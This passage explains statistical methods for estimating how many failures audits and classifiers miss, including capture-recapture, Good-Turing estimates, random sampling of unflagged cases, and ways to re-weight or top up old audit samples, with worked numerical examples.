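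Suppose the first audit found 40 failures and the second found 30, of which 12 were the same. The second audit found 12 of the 40 failures already known, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all failures, its 30 finds imply a total of 100:

estimated total = (finds in first audit × finds in second audit) ÷ shared finds = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The audits found 58 different failures between them (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 are still unfound. This is a rough figure. A standard small-sample version of the formula gives a total of 97, with a 95% confidence interval of about 65 to 129, so about 7 to 71 failures could remain.

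The calculation assumes that the set of failures didn't change between the audits, that reviewers can tell when they have found the same failure twice, and that finding a failure in one audit doesn't change its chance of being found in the other. Focused searches usually break the last assumption. Suppose there are 100 failures, half in easy places and half in hard ones. The next table shows the average results if the audits still find 40 and 30 failures, but each concentrates on one kind of place.

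| Where the audits concentrated | Shared finds | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | Actually unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concentration | 12 | 100 | 42 | 42 |
| Both on the easy places | 18 | 67 | 15 | 48 |
| One on the easy places, one on the hard | 6 | 200 | 136 | 36 |

In the second row, the first audit finds 70% of the failures in easy places and 10% of those in hard ones, and the second finds 50% and 10%. Many of the failures they find are the same, so the search looks nearly complete when almost half of the failures are still hidden. Two audits that use the same keywords or classifier are likely to produce this error.

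In the snare experiment in Cambodia, the researchers hid 115 snares, and the two searches found about 23 each, with 11 in common. Capture-recapture would give a total of about 48, less than half the true number.

A record of effort can help here. In the second row of the table, separate estimates for the easy and hard places would each give the correct total of 50, on average. But the expected overlap in the hard places is half a failure, so most pairs of audits would share no finds there, and the formula is useless without any overlap. If neither audit can detect some subtype, no analysis of their overlap will reveal it.

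### Good-Turing: subtypes seen only once

A single audit can also provide a warning about missing subtypes. The Good-Turing estimate says that

chance that the next find is a new subtype ≈ subtypes found exactly once ÷ total finds

To see why, suppose we set aside one find at random. Its subtype will be missing from the rest only if the audit found that subtype exactly once. If an audit found 60 failures and six subtypes appeared once, about 10% of further finds should belong to new subtypes. An estimate based on so few subtypes is rough, and it also depends on how finely we divide the failures.

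The Good-Turing estimate describes what the same search would find next, which may be very different from what remains in the population. In the earlier example, with one common subtype and nine rare ones, a hundred finds from the focused search would include about three rare subtypes seen exactly once. Good-Turing would therefore put the chance that the next find is a new subtype at about 3%, although the unseen subtypes make up 19% of all failures. A high estimate is a good reason to keep searching, but a low one may only mean that few new subtypes are left in the places already being searched.

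### Reading a random sample of unflagged cases

A random sample of cases that no audit or classifier flagged avoids this dependence on the search. It serves the same purpose as the IRS's random tax audits, but it can require many reviews.

Suppose the 42 unfound failures are among 50,000 unflagged messages. Reading 300 random messages without finding a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, which still allows up to 500 failures. Showing that there are probably no more than 42 would require reading about 3,600 messages without finding a failure. Estimating the number of failures with a typical error of a third would require reading about 11,000, because the sample needs to contain about nine failures.

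*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows why the unflagged cases are worth reading. The paper studies pay for remote work, using 35,618 LinkedIn job adverts that a language model had labelled as remote or not. About 95% of the model's flags were correct according to the text, so an ordinary check of flagged adverts would have found few errors. But the model had missed 55% of the jobs that employers marked as remote. The missed jobs also paid more, probably because the model often missed brief mentions of remote work in long adverts, which were often for better-paid jobs.

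About half of the missed adverts did not state where people would work, so better reading of the text could not have corrected all the misses. But many gave their location only as "United States", and nearly all adverts with that location were remote. Treating them as remote raised the model's recall from 45% to 72%.

#### A pilot and a second round

Farahat recommends auditing in two rounds:

1. Sort the cases into ten groups by how likely the classifier is to flag cases with similar background features, and divide each group into flagged and unflagged cases.
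2. Read a pilot sample of 150 to 300 cases, with at least two from each of these 20 parts.
3. Use the pilot to decide where a second round would reduce uncertainty most, then draw more cases there.

For a simple failure rate, the number of cases to read in each group should be proportional to *N* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *N* is the number of cases in the group and *p* is their estimated failure rate. Suppose 45,000 messages have a failure rate of 0.1% and another 5,000 have a rate of 2%. The smaller group should get about a third of the reviews, although it has only a tenth of the messages. If the pilot finds no failures in a group, the formula would give that group no further reviews. Farahat avoids this by setting *p* to an upper limit of 3 divided by the number of cases read, instead of zero.

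In the LinkedIn study, the whole audit covered 650 adverts, but the pilot of 350 was enough to show that missed remote jobs caused most of the error in the pay estimate. The largest unflagged part contained 28,500 adverts with no remote-work keywords. Farahat's readers checked 336 of these and found no remote jobs, which puts the rate of missed remote jobs there below about 0.9%, or roughly 250 adverts.

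That limit assumes the readers made no mistakes. An AI system, Claude, did the first reading. A person then rechecked a random sample of 38 adverts that Claude had called on-site or uninformative, and overturned none of the decisions that mattered. By the same rule, the error rate could still be as high as about 8%.

The pilot sizes are also too small for rare failures. About 13% of the LinkedIn jobs were remote, so a random sample of 250 would contain about 18 that the model had missed. At a prevalence of 0.04%, a random sample of 300 messages would contain no failures about nine times in ten. A developer could still use the two-round design, but would need thousands of reviews or a way to find the parts of the traffic where missed failures are more common.

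### Topping up a selective audit

An organisation that needs a representative test set doesn't always have to start again. Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden (2021), in *A note on efficient audit sample selection*, give a method for reusing old audit cases. It requires two facts about every case in the population: a provisional label, such as an existing classifier's decision (*x*), and some background features (*y*), such as the type of account. The aim is a sample in which

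P(in the sample | *x*, *y*) = P(in the sample | *y*)

Among cases with the same background features, those that the classifier flagged should therefore be no more likely to be in the sample than those it didn't. The method measures how far a sample is from this condition with a quantity called the deviance:

*D* = 2 × Σ count × ln(count ÷ expected count)

The sum covers the cases inside and outside the sample for each combination of *x* and *y*, and the expected counts are those that would satisfy the condition. A program searches for how many cases to add and remove to make *D* small, within limits the user sets. The user then draws those cases at random from each combination.

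Suppose a classifier flagged 1,000 of 10,000 messages from one type of account, and an earlier audit checked 100 flagged messages and 60 unflagged ones. A representative sample would have nine unflagged messages for every flagged one.

| Option | Flagged | Unflagged | New reviews | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old audit as it stands | 100 | 60 | 0 | About 270 |
| Keep every old case | 100 | 900 | 840 | 0 |
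| Remove 80 flagged cases | 20 | 180 | 120 | 0 |

If the developer removes 80 of the 160 old messages and reviews 120 new ones, the remaining old messages and the new ones form a representative sample of 200. A fresh sample of that size would take 200 new reviews. The developer can still train on the 80 removed messages. Alternatively, the developer can keep all 160 old messages and weight them, counting each flagged message 10 times and each unflagged one 150 times. This needs no new reviews, but it estimates failures among unflagged messages less precisely.

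Boeschoten and colleagues applied their method to a register of about two million business establishments to check the economic sector recorded for each. About 174,000 had already been audited or had matching codes in at least three sources, but some sectors had received much more attention than others. The researchers made the sample acceptably representative by adding 1,200 establishments and removing 144,000, although real estate and science were still underrepresented.

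All these options assume that the old audit chose cases using no information about the truth beyond *x* and *y*. Suppose instead that the 60 unflagged messages in the example came from tips, and 10% of them were failures, compared with 0.5% of unflagged messages in general. The topped-up sample of 180 unflagged messages would contain six failures from the old cases and about 0.6 from the 120 new ones. Its failure rate would be 3.7%, about seven times too high, even though *D* is 0. If the organisation doesn't know why reviewers chose the old cases, using them only for training is safer.

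Boeschoten and colleagues suggest using their method to repair test sets collected with keywords, such as police records of possible cybercrime. For this to work, the background features should probably include whether a record contains the keywords. The old audit can then supply records that contain them, but reviewers still have to draw a new sample of the rest.

### How audits age

An audit describes the population as it was when reviewers looked. What they found may since have been fixed, deterred or disguised, and each affects the old record differently.

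Fixing failures between audits can distort capture-recapture estimates. Suppose the first audit finds 40 of 100 failures and the organisation fixes 20 of them. If the second audit finds 30% of the remaining 80, it will find 24, including six of the 20 known failures still present. The usual formula gives 40 × 24 ÷ 6 = 160, which is far too high. Counting only the 20 remaining known failures gives 20 × 24 ÷ 6 = 80, the correct number at the time of the second audit. The organisation therefore needs to record what it fixed and when.

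Deterrence makes old finds a poor guide to location. If poachers leave a valley after patrols find their snares, rangers who follow a model trained on those finds will keep searching there. The finds may still show what a snare site looks like. Similarly, old examples of failures can remain useful for recognising failures even when they no longer help predict where failures occur.

Disguise has the opposite effect. The same people may continue in the same places, but what they do no longer resembles the old examples. A random sample will include these new forms, but reviewers may label them clean if they rely on the old examples to decide what counts as a failure.

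Clean labels can also go out of date. An account or a square of forest can change after reviewers check it, so an old clean label shows only that they found nothing on that date. The text of a message doesn't change, so a correct label stays correct unless the policy or its interpretation changes.

A developer can check how outdated an audit is by drawing a small random sample of new cases and comparing it with the old record. If a classifier trained on the old failures misses many of the new ones, the developer needs more recent examples. When failures are too rare to show up in a small sample, a new focused search can still find new kinds of failure, though it can't show how common they are.
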